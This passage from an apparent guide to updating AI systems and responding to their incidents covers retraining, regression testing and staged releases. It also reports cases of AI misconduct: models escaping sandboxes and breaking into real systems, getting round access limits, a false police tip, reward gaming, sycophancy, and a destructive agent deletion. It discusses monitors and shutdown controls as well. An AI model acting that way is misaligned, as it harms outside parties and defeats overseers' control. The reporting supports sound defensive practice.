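Diagnosis helps because retraining can't fix many of the faults that set off alarms. If the assistant quotes an old returns policy, someone needs to correct the help page, and if a data feed breaks, someone needs to repair it. Sometimes an alarm goes off when there is no fault. In a set of fraud records that Dasari considered using, 190 of 428 inputs had shifted significantly, but the model's accuracy did not consistently fall. However, diagnosis takes time and skilled staff, and errors continue in the meantime unless the organisation switches to a fallback.

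A reasonable compromise is to train a candidate model on a schedule and have alarms prompt a person to investigate. The candidate replaces the current model only if it passes the release steps. The schedule also has to allow time for these steps. In Dasari's simulations, a new retraining could not start until the last one had taken effect, so when the process took slightly longer than the interval, every other retraining was skipped. Similarly, a team that plans weekly releases but needs eight days for each will release only once a fortnight.

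### How retraining can make a model worse

Recent data may contain the fault that set off the alarm. Suppose a hospital's laboratory link records missing results as zeros for ten days. If the hospital retrains its model on the last 30 days, a third of the examples are faulty, and the model may learn to treat a zero as a sign of a healthy patient. If so, it will make new errors once the link works again. Before retraining, someone should compare the new data with older data and remove periods with known faults.

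A model's own decisions can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks 1,000 payments a week, of which 600 are fraudulent. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, retraining will teach the model to treat the 400 honest payments as fraudulent, and it will block more like them. If the bank leaves out all blocked payments, the training data will contain few examples of the fraud the model is best at catching. The bank can get better data by investigating a random sample of blocked payments and giving each sampled payment extra weight in training to represent those it did not investigate.

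Retraining can also make a model worse for small groups, especially if the organisation trains only on its newest data. Suppose 1 in 200 patients at a hospital has a rare condition. One month of data, covering 4,000 patients, includes about 20 of them, while three years of data include about 720. If accuracy for this group falls from 90% to 60% after retraining on one month, overall accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points. The test set therefore needs enough cases from each important group, and each group needs its own threshold. Training on the full history keeps more of the rare cases, but it also keeps patterns that no longer apply.

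In Dasari's loan data, models that already learned from every loan as its outcome arrived were slightly less accurate when they were also fully retrained on a schedule (70.2%, against 71.5% for those never fully retrained). Full retraining used a small recent sample and briefly discarded some of what the model had learned.

### Newly wrong answers behind a better average

A new version can be more accurate on average and still fail in cases the old one handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these cases "negative flips" and measures their share of all cases.

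Suppose the retailer tests a new version of its assistant and now counts incomplete answers as wrong, along with false ones. By this stricter standard, the old version gets 95% of answers right and the new one gets 96%. The table shows how this could affect 20,000 conversations a day.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 18,600 (93%) | 400 (2%) |
| **Old version wrong** | 600 (3%) | 400 (2%) |

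Each day, the new version corrects 600 of the old version's wrong answers but gets 400 wrong that the old version got right. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests dividing the number of newly wrong answers by the new version's total errors. Here that is 2%/4%, so half of the new version's errors would not have occurred without the update.

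The value of the update depends on which answers changed. If every error costs $30, the corrections save $18,000 a day and the new errors cost $12,000. But if the new errors are mostly about refunds and cost $60 each, they come to $24,000, and the more accurate version loses the retailer $6,000 a day. New errors can also do extra harm where staff and regular customers have learned to trust the assistant and no longer check its answers.

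Real updates follow the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small language models whose files anyone can download. Some of their results were:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
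| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Short programming tasks | +2.2 points | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Difficult multiple-choice questions | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Difficult multiple-choice questions | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |

The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the loss. The old models got fewer than half of the questions right, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips where the overall gain was smaller, so a small improvement needs at least as careful a check as a large one.

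Random variation can look like a negative flip. If an assistant has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly on any run, about 4.75% of its answers (0.95 × 0.05) will change from right to wrong between two runs of the same version. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making the models always choose the most likely next word. A team that tests a live assistant with its normal settings should ask each question several times and compare how often each version gets it right.

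On a test set of 1,000 questions, the retailer would expect about 20 newly wrong answers, few enough for someone to read them all. The release rule could limit their total and allow none about allergens or personal data. Developers can also reduce negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier methods that cap the flip rate, train the new model partly to imitate the old one, or combine several models.

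Another option is to keep the old model for some cases. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three examples, by 1.8 points. The benefit was limited because the old model also got questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. If most of the retailer's new errors concern refunds, it would be simpler to leave all refund questions with the old version until the new one improves.

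### From the test set to full release

A release should begin with a fixed test set, meaning questions with known right answers that nobody uses for training. The set should include ordinary questions, rare but serious ones, and every failure the organisation has already fixed. The team runs the current version and the new one on the same questions on the same day. If the team keeps adjusting the new version until it passes, it will fit that version to the test, so it should keep some questions back for a final check.

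The next step is silent running. The new version receives real questions alongside the current one, but customers see only the current version's replies. This shows how the new version handles questions the test writers did not think of. The new version has to use stand-ins for any tool that changes something, or customers could receive two refunds. Silent running is less informative for long conversations, because the customer is responding to the current version's replies, not the new version's.

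The team then gives the new version a small share of real traffic. If the retailer starts with 5%, the new version handles 1,000 conversations a day and produces about 20 newly wrong answers, instead of 400 with all the traffic. Software should choose customers for the new version at random and keep each customer on the same version throughout. Both versions should run at the same time, because comparing the new version on a busy Monday with the old one on the previous Sunday would make the new one look worse. The trial should include a weekend and last until the team has reviewed as many conversations as it needs.

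Even a careful trial can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has only about a 50% chance of appearing in a week-long trial on 5% of traffic. The retailer should therefore increase the share of traffic in steps and watch more closely than usual in the days after full release.

The team should also practise a rollback, and time it, before the first customer sees the new version. Returning to the old model may not be enough if the instructions, document index or software around it have also changed, so the team needs to store all of these together. An old version may also contain outdated facts. If the retailer has since shortened its returns period, a rollback could bring back the 30-day answer. The team cannot reverse some effects, such as refunds already paid.

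### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed through several of these steps. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it published a longer account of the training and the release decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A team should therefore test the exact combination it plans to release, even if it has tested each change separately.

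The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its release checks. The expert testers who sensed a problem did not identify it as sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI overruled their doubts based on its trial with a small number of users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

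The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of clicks. A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. The trial needed a separate measure, such as experts' judgement of whether the model had been right to agree with users.

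The release had begun on Thursday 24 April, so some users had the update for up to five days before the rollback was complete. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable. The new standing instructions had reduced much of the harm by then, so a quick partial remedy is valuable even to a company that can restore the old version within a day.

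OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if they were hard to measure and user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI made these commitments in its own accounts, which give no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

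### Models run by a supplier

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A company whose employees used ChatGPT for work would have had no reason to test it again that week. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. A deployer still shouldn't rely only on such announcements, because Chauvin and colleagues found suspected undisclosed changes.

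Where a supplier offers fixed versions, the deployer should usually choose one over a name that always points to the latest model. The deployer can then compare versions before switching and decide when to switch. But a fixed version may fix only the model, so the supplier can still change its servers, safety filters or default settings. The faults at Anthropic in August 2025 show that such changes can make answers worse even when the model stays the same.

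Suppliers also retire fixed versions. If the retailer needs two weeks each for fixed tests, silent running and a trial on a small share of traffic, checking a replacement takes six weeks, or twelve if the first candidate fails and the team starts again. With only 30 days' notice, the retailer would have to skip steps or lose its assistant. Someone should keep a list of retirement dates and start work well before each one. The retailer can't roll back to a version after it is retired, so the fallback may have to be staff or another supplier's model.

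The deployer needs its own regression test, a set of cases it reruns after every change to check that what used to work still does. A supplier's published scores are little evidence of whether the model will correctly answer questions about the retailer's returns policy. The deployer should keep the questions, right answers and past results in its own files, even if a contractor runs the test, so that it can take them to a new supplier. It should also keep the questions private, because a future model could otherwise learn the answers during training.

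Contract terms can make this work much easier. The deployer should ask for:

- notice before any change to the model, its filters or its default settings, long enough to complete the release steps
- a period in which the old and new versions are both available
- a dated record of changes, including urgent security fixes that the supplier could not announce beforehand
- a named contact who can investigate a sudden fall in quality

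A small company may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It can still run its regression test every day and avoid building its assistant around features that only one supplier offers.

### Instructions, documents and tools

Sheng and Lu note that changes to a model's instructions or surrounding software can also cause errors on questions it used to answer correctly. Such changes are quick to make, so people are more likely to skip the tests. Organisations should test each new instruction with the whole test set, including subjects that seem unrelated to it, because narrower tests can miss errors, as they did with Anthropic's instruction to keep replies short.

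A common problem with documents is that the same rule appears in several places. If an employee corrects the returns period on one help page but a second page still gives the old one, the assistant may use either. After each edit, software can run the fixed questions on that subject through the assistant and compare the answers with the new policy. The software should also check that the system has stopped using stored copies of the old page.

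A tool can change without producing a visible error. Suppose the company that runs a hotel's booking system switches the date format from day/month to month/day. The hotel's AI assistant still sends 03/04 for 3 April, the system accepts it, and the guest gets a room on 4 March. A daily test booking with a known date would catch this, as long as the booking is cancelled afterwards.

Some changes, such as an instruction that stops the assistant from revealing addresses, can't wait for every check. The team can release an urgent fix after a short test, run the remaining tests the same day, and record who approved the exception. If half of all changes are urgent, the normal process is probably too slow.

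### Approving future retraining in advance

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so later changes often need a new submission. This doesn't suit AI models that manufacturers want to retrain regularly. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes together with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

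The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and how often it expects to make them.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the events that will trigger retraining and the results a new version must achieve.
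- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping the share of real cases it detects within an agreed margin of the original. If the retrained model meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it, update the instructions for use and inform users. If it fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the protocol should require the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the change.

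The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose the original detects 90% of cases, and a new version may fall at most 2 percentage points below the version it is compared with. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five retrainings could reduce detection to 80% while staying within that margin. Comparing each version with the original keeps detection at 88% or above. Comparing it with the latest version shows whether users would lose an improvement they already have.

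A plan covers only what it describes. In the same example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. A manufacturer also needs a new submission if it otherwise follows its plan but uses a different method to establish the right answers. The guidance includes a question about whether the manufacturer has criteria for rolling back an update.

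Fibresolve, for example, is software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the developers had to check that it was not inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients. They kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

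Most manufacturers have not adopted these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a research letter that calls the low uptake a "missed opportunity". But some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models, and others may find it hard to specify changes years ahead.

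The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. No new assessment is needed for changes that the provider defined in advance during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of these changes has to be.

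Organisations outside medicine can write a much shorter plan. The retailer's plan could let its head of quality and lead engineer release a new model without a management meeting. The model would first have to do at least as well on the test set as both the original and current versions, give no newly wrong answers about allergens or personal data, and run on 5% of traffic for a week without a serious error. The plan would not cover adding a new language or a tool that issues refunds, so a senior manager would have to approve either one separately.

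## Responding to an incident, step by step

The response to an incident has eleven steps: declare the incident, grade its severity, contain the harm, preserve evidence, find the people affected, diagnose the cause, notify, repair, restore the service, compensate, and review. The steps overlap, because staff often have to contain the harm before they know how bad it is, and warn customers before they know the cause.

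### How AI incidents differ from ordinary software faults

Software engineers and cybersecurity teams have long used similar steps, but AI systems make several of them harder. For example, a fault may not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce it. If the system answers a question wrongly one time in 20, the engineer has to ask that question 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error.

There may also be no faulty line of code to find. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's theory of accidents, in which normal variation in several steps can combine to cause harm even though no component fails. For example, a plausible but wrong answer may pass through review, publication and a decision while each step works as intended. The team then has to study how the parts interacted.

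Fixing one failure can cause another, as when stricter refund rules lead to wrongful refusals. Training carries a similar risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company responded after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic built software that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment, but had to modify it before using it in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitoring.

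Finally, the model provider may hold some of the logs, so the deployer and the provider have to divide the work. It helps to agree in the contract who does what.

| Step | Deployer | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Declare and grade | Judges the harm to its own customers | Judges whether other deployers have the same fault |
| Contain | Switches off its system or one function | Restricts or withdraws the model |
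| Preserve evidence | Saves conversations, instructions and documents | Saves server logs and the model version |
| Find the people affected | Searches its own records | Tells deployers which requests the fault touched |
| Diagnose | Tests its instructions, documents and tools | Tests the model, its filters and its servers |
| Notify and compensate | Deals with its customers | Deals with its deployers |
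| Repair and restore | Fixes its own parts and reruns its tests | Fixes the model or service and announces the change |

The deployer and its supplier may each have to report the incident to the authorities. If it is unclear who is at fault, the deployer should respond as if the fault were its own, because its customers can't wait for the supplier to reply.

### Declaring an incident and grading its severity

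Declaring an incident puts one person in charge and allows others to drop their normal work. Any employee should be able to ask for an incident to be declared, and the person on call should be able to declare one alone. A false alarm wastes perhaps an hour of a few people's time. Waiting for proof is often worse, because the harm continues in the meantime.

For the most serious risks, an organisation can set a deadline for showing that an alarm is false. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had adopted such a rule for training and testing its models. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, but it limits how long a run can continue while staff discuss an alarm.

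People working to a deadline may also dismiss alarms too easily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about training environments as false, which left flawed environments in use for too long. Anyone who dismisses a serious alarm should have to write down why, and a second person should check the reason.

The severity grade determines how quickly staff must act and who leads. The retailer with 20,000 support conversations a day might use these four grades:

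| Grade | Meaning | Example | Contain within | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious or irreversible harm, or a loss that is growing fast | Wrong advice about allergens, stolen accounts | 15 minutes | Person on call, then a senior manager |
| 2 | Many customers lose money or rights that the retailer can restore | Wrongful refusals of refunds | 1 hour | Head of quality |
| 3 | Inconvenience for a few customers | Wrong opening hours for one shop | 1 working day | Owner of the page |
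| 4 | Near miss that harmed nobody | A filter blocks a reply containing another customer's address | No harm to contain, but review within a week | Engineer |

Staff should grade an incident by its plausible harm, not only the harm they have confirmed, and lower the grade later if the facts allow. A single complaint about a leaked address should start at grade 1 because staff cannot yet know whether it is the only leak.

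Near misses don't require an out-of-hours response, but the review should be as thorough as if the harm had occurred. At PocketOS, a review of only the final loss would have missed how close the company came to losing months of records.

### Containing the harm

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five ways a developer can restrict a model after release. The paper is about catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, but the retailer has the same options.

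| Restriction | At the retailer | What speaks for it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict certain users | Block an account that is extracting discounts | Nobody else notices | The person may open another account |
| Limit how often people can use it | Cap the number of refunds per hour | Slows the harm while staff investigate | Some harm continues |
| Remove a capability | Disable the refund tool | Stops one kind of action completely | Staff have to issue refunds |
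| Forbid a use | Send all questions about allergens to staff | Keeps the rest of the service running | Software has to recognise the subject |
| Shut down | Replace the assistant with a form and a phone number | Works even if nobody understands the fault | Every customer loses the service |

Disabling one function usually creates much less work for staff than a full shutdown. If 3% of the retailer's conversations concern faulty goods, sending those to staff adds 25 conversations an hour on average. At six minutes per conversation, that is enough work for two or three people. A full shutdown would send staff all 833 conversations an hour, enough for 83 people.

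Disabling one subject is cheaper than a full shutdown, but it is safe only if the team knows how far the fault extends. If a wrong answer about faulty goods comes from a page that the assistant uses only for that subject, disabling the subject is enough. If the cause could be a change to the model, other answers may be wrong too. Suppose a full shutdown costs the retailer $3,000 an hour more than disabling one subject, and there is a 20% chance that the fault has spread to other subjects. On average, the full shutdown is worth it if a wider fault would do more than $15,000 of harm an hour. When the possible harm is irreversible, the team should shut the whole system down first, then reopen the parts it has shown to work.

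Shutting down an AI system can itself cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which criminals and political groups misuse a model after its developer raises the limit on how often people can use it. The developer restores the old limit but exempts customers it has already approved, such as emergency services, and helps other safety-critical customers switch to a fallback. A deployer that provides an essential service should find out before an incident whether its supplier would exempt it. Their framework does not apply to models whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. A deployer that runs its own copy has to contain the fault itself.

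O'Brien and colleagues also warn that developers may hesitate to restrict a model because of lost income, damage to their reputation, legal risk and competition. Any company faces some of these pressures, so there is good reason to set the criteria for a shutdown before an incident, when no sales depend on them.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Deciding to stop a system helps only if the shutdown mechanism works. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Under the rule from August, staff should have paused it within 30 minutes of the alarm, about two hours before it stopped.

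OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, and announced better security on 18 August. A new breach came 33 days later, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* explained in November. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August improvements were insufficient.

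This time OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It told reporters that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Since the restart, OpenAI has run its most advanced training without live internet access and has had its strongest models continually test the barriers.

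OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any job that runs a model on the company's research computers. It halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room goes down. Stopping when the control system fails is a sensible default for research, where a stopped job rarely hurts anyone, but it would be dangerous for a hospital alarm that staff rely on or a vehicle in the middle of a junction.

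The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. If detection takes 15 minutes and staff use the full 30 minutes they have to rule out a false alarm, the switch accounts for about 1% of the total. A retailer whose engineers need five minutes to disable a tool would therefore gain little from a faster switch, and more from letting the person on call use it without asking permission.

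### Preserving evidence and finding the people affected

Before anyone repairs the system, an engineer should save the faulty version, its instructions and settings, the documents it could read and the relevant logs. The organisation should also suspend automatic deletion and ask the supplier in writing to do the same. This takes minutes if the organisation already stores versions together, and it helps a provider comply with the EU rule against altering a system before the authorities have been informed.

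The team then has to find everyone the fault may have harmed, including those who never complained. It can search broadly, which takes longer and returns many harmless cases, or narrowly, which is faster but misses people. Anthropic did both after its security tests went wrong. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first had an AI agent search for tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. This produced about 141,000 transcripts and three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed.

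Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Publishing the early result was reasonable because the affected organisations needed to know, but a company that publishes early should say that its search is incomplete.

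An organisation can estimate how many cases it has missed by running two different searches. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, of which *m* are the same, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Biologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same cases, such as conversations in Polish, the estimate will be too low.

### A false tip to the police

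The severity of the cases a company looks for also limits what it finds. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which contained the police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade actions such as logging in, buying anything or submitting anything "destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

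Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, and that neither the company nor the police knew of it until then. The time to detection was 72 days. Anthropic published its findings 11 days later, on 9 October. The police said the tip had gone to spam and nobody had investigated it, but called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

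Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

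Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal impact. In the police case that was partly luck, because a spam filter in Philadelphia kept the false statement from reaching detectives. Anthropic also took into account what could have happened, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A research team can usually accept such a broad restriction, but a company whose customers depend on the system may need a narrower one.

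### Diagnosing the cause

The most useful test is to rerun the conversation that went wrong and change one thing at a time. The team can restore the old instructions, then the old documents, then the old model, and run each version enough times to distinguish a real difference from random variation. If an answer is wrong in 20 of 50 runs with a new document and in none of 50 with the old one, the new document is almost certainly part of the cause.

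Anthropic used this method to test whether its models had attacked real systems by mistake, since they had been told that their environments were simulated. It changed a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain its behaviour. Asking the model for its reasons would have produced weaker evidence, as it did when the PocketOS agent was explaining the deletion it had carried out.

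A full diagnosis can take weeks, so containment should not depend on it. To resume service safely, a team needs to know which change makes the fault disappear and whether that change causes new ones. The team may never learn exactly why a model reacted to a particular sentence.

### Notifying and compensating

Those affected by an incident may be able to limit the damage only if they hear about it quickly, and they may have no other way to find out. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had noticed before Anthropic told them. Organisations often prefer to wait until they understand an incident before telling anyone, because an early notice can contain errors and alarm people unnecessarily. They can instead send a short first message explaining what happened, what the recipient should do and when more information will follow. Legal reporting deadlines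 may also prevent them from waiting.

The organisation also has to choose whether to contact everyone who might have been harmed or only the people it knows were. Contacting everyone suits serious harms, such as wrong advice about allergens, because a needless warning does much less harm than a missed one. For small financial losses, it is kinder to write only to those who lost money and put a notice on the website for the rest.

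The main choice in compensating people is whether to pay them automatically or ask them to file claims. Asking for claims screens out people who lost nothing, but most people with small losses never file. Suppose 1,000 customers each lost $20 and one in ten files a claim. The company pays $2,000 and keeps $18,000 that it owes. Automatic payment is fairer when the company's own records show who lost what. When the records don't show the loss, as with wasted time or a missed trip, people have to explain it.

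### Repairing and restoring the system

The team can choose from four kinds of repair. If a wrong document or setting caused the incident, correcting it removes the cause. Adding an instruction or a filter is fast, but it may fail when customers phrase things differently. A rollback restores familiar behaviour quickly if the team has practised rollbacks, but it also brings back old faults. Retraining can change what the model has learned, but it takes longest and has the least predictable side effects.

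Developers can also combine these responses. In February 2026 Anthropic saw that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. The company went back to a version from three days earlier, then changed the training environments so the model would not relearn these habits. With a rollback alone, the model would probably have been gaming its rewards again after another three days.

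Tests of a repair should cover related cases as well as the original fault. After fixing wrongful refusals, for instance, the team should check that the assistant still refuses invalid claims.

Service can then return in stages. When Anthropic paused some of its work after the incidents in July, it restarted internal security tests once it had new monitoring and stronger isolation. Most of the paused training followed, but some high-risk environments stayed off until people had reviewed them or better monitoring was ready. Someone should write down the conditions for each stage at the time of the shutdown, before pressure to reopen builds. For the most powerful models, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would also require structured safety documentation before training continues. A retailer can manage with one page that lists the tests, their results and the person who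 approved the restart.

### A worked example

Suppose the retailer publishes a new help page on Monday at 10:00. It gives customers 14 days to return unwanted goods but doesn't mention faulty goods, which the retailer takes back for two years. The assistant starts telling some customers with faulty goods that they are too late to return them. No single part is broken, because what the page says is accurate and the assistant is following its instruction to rely on the help pages.

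About 300 conversations a day concern faulty goods more than 14 days old. The assistant wrongly refuses the customer in 40% of them, which is about 120 a day, or five an hour.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The fault begins |
| Tuesday 15:00 | A customer phones to complain that the assistant refused to take back a broken kettle |
| 15:15 | The person on call asks the assistant the same question ten times, gets four wrong answers, and declares an incident at grade 2 |
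| 16:00 | The assistant starts to pass all questions about faulty goods to staff |
| 16:20 | An engineer saves the page, instructions, model version and logs, and suspends deletion |
| Wednesday 12:00 | Staff finish reading the conversations that two searches found |
| 14:00 | Tests give 21 wrong answers out of 50 with the new page and none out of 50 with the old one |
| 16:00 | The retailer writes to the customers it wrongly refused |
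| Thursday 11:00 | The first repair fails its tests |
| 16:00 | The second repair passes |
| Friday 10:00 | The assistant again answers 5% of questions about faulty goods |
| Next Wednesday | It answers all of them |
| Two weeks after the complaint | The closing review takes place |

The fault lasted 30 hours, during which the assistant had 25,000 conversations. One search, for words such as "broken", found 130 wrongful refusals. Another, for customers who had asked about an order more than 14 days old and received no return label, found 120, including 104 that the first search had also found. Together the searches found 146 different cases. The estimated total is 130 × 120 / 104, or 150, so they probably missed about four.

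The 146 conversations came from 140 customers, because a few had asked more than once. The retailer has contact details for 128 of them and writes to each. It also puts a notice on the returns page and in the chat window to reach the other 12 and the customers in the missing cases. It does not contact everyone who asked about faulty goods, in about 750 conversations, because most of them got a correct answer. Each of the 140 customers can return the item and receives a $10 voucher. The vouchers cost the retailer at most $1,400, on top of the refunds and replacements it already owed.

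The first fix added a sentence to the page saying that the 14-day limit does not apply to faulty goods. This stopped the wrongful refusals, but in 6 of 50 tests the assistant now accepted late returns of goods that customers didn't like. The second version defined "faulty" and passed both sets of tests.

At the closing review, the team works out how long each stage of the incident took. The fault ran for 29 hours before the first complaint and for one hour after it. Containing it within half an hour of the complaint would have spared two or three customers. A test question about a faulty item bought three weeks earlier could have spared every affected customer. Asking it once before publishing the page would have given a 40% chance of seeing the error, and asking it ten times would have given a chance of over 99%. The team therefore decides to add the question to the test set, names the employee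 who will do it and sets a date. It closes the review only when someone has checked that the new test fails on the old page.

Outsiders should help investigate a serious incident, since the people who built a system may overlook their own assumptions. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently investigate its security incidents. For the retailer's grade 2 incident, a manager from another department is probably enough.

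### What organisations are reported to do

Popchanovska and colleagues give the broadest picture of how organisations respond in public. They collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, each represented by one media article. A language model extracted the reported responses, and the researchers classified 6,893 entries. They began with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and added four categories for responses that did not fit:

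- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

Between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries included at least one of the added types, which suggests that guidance written mainly to prevent failures leaves out much of what happens after one. This does not mean that most organisations deny their failures or end up in court, because the added types also include restrictions on a system, which are often the right response. The study also covers actions by parties other than the organisation at fault.

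The study does not measure whether organisations carried out the responses they announced, or whether any response worked. Because it relies on media reports, it is more likely to include a lawsuit than a quiet correction to a help page. An article written on the day of an incident may also miss the later response, as early reports about PocketOS missed the recovery of its data.

Popchanovska and colleagues say denial can prolong harm. They use a theory of crisis communication that divides public responses into denial, playing down the organisation's responsibility, and rebuilding trust through an apology or compensation. Denial may protect a reputation for a while, but it can delay the information that regulators, courts and the public need to stop the harm. It doesn't always save money either, as Air Canada found in the Moffatt case. An organisation that isn't sure whether it was at fault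 can say so and still tell people how to protect themselves.

### Published frameworks and rehearsals

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They based these stages on cybersecurity practice, and they closely resemble those in NIST's 2012 guide to computer security incidents, which were preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. The main difference is that an AI team may have no equivalent of the intruder or malicious software that a security team tries to eradicate. O'Brien and colleagues therefore say more about partial restrictions and about customers who depend on the model.

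Their framework suits a provider better than a deployer, because many of its measures involve controlling who can use a model. A deployer could take its overall structure from NIST, its containment options from O'Brien and colleagues, and its time limits from a rule like OpenAI's. It would still need to write down its own severity grades, phone numbers and fallbacks.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked possible work on AI security. They ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important areas. The ranking reflects their opinions rather than results, and the paper discloses that some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services.

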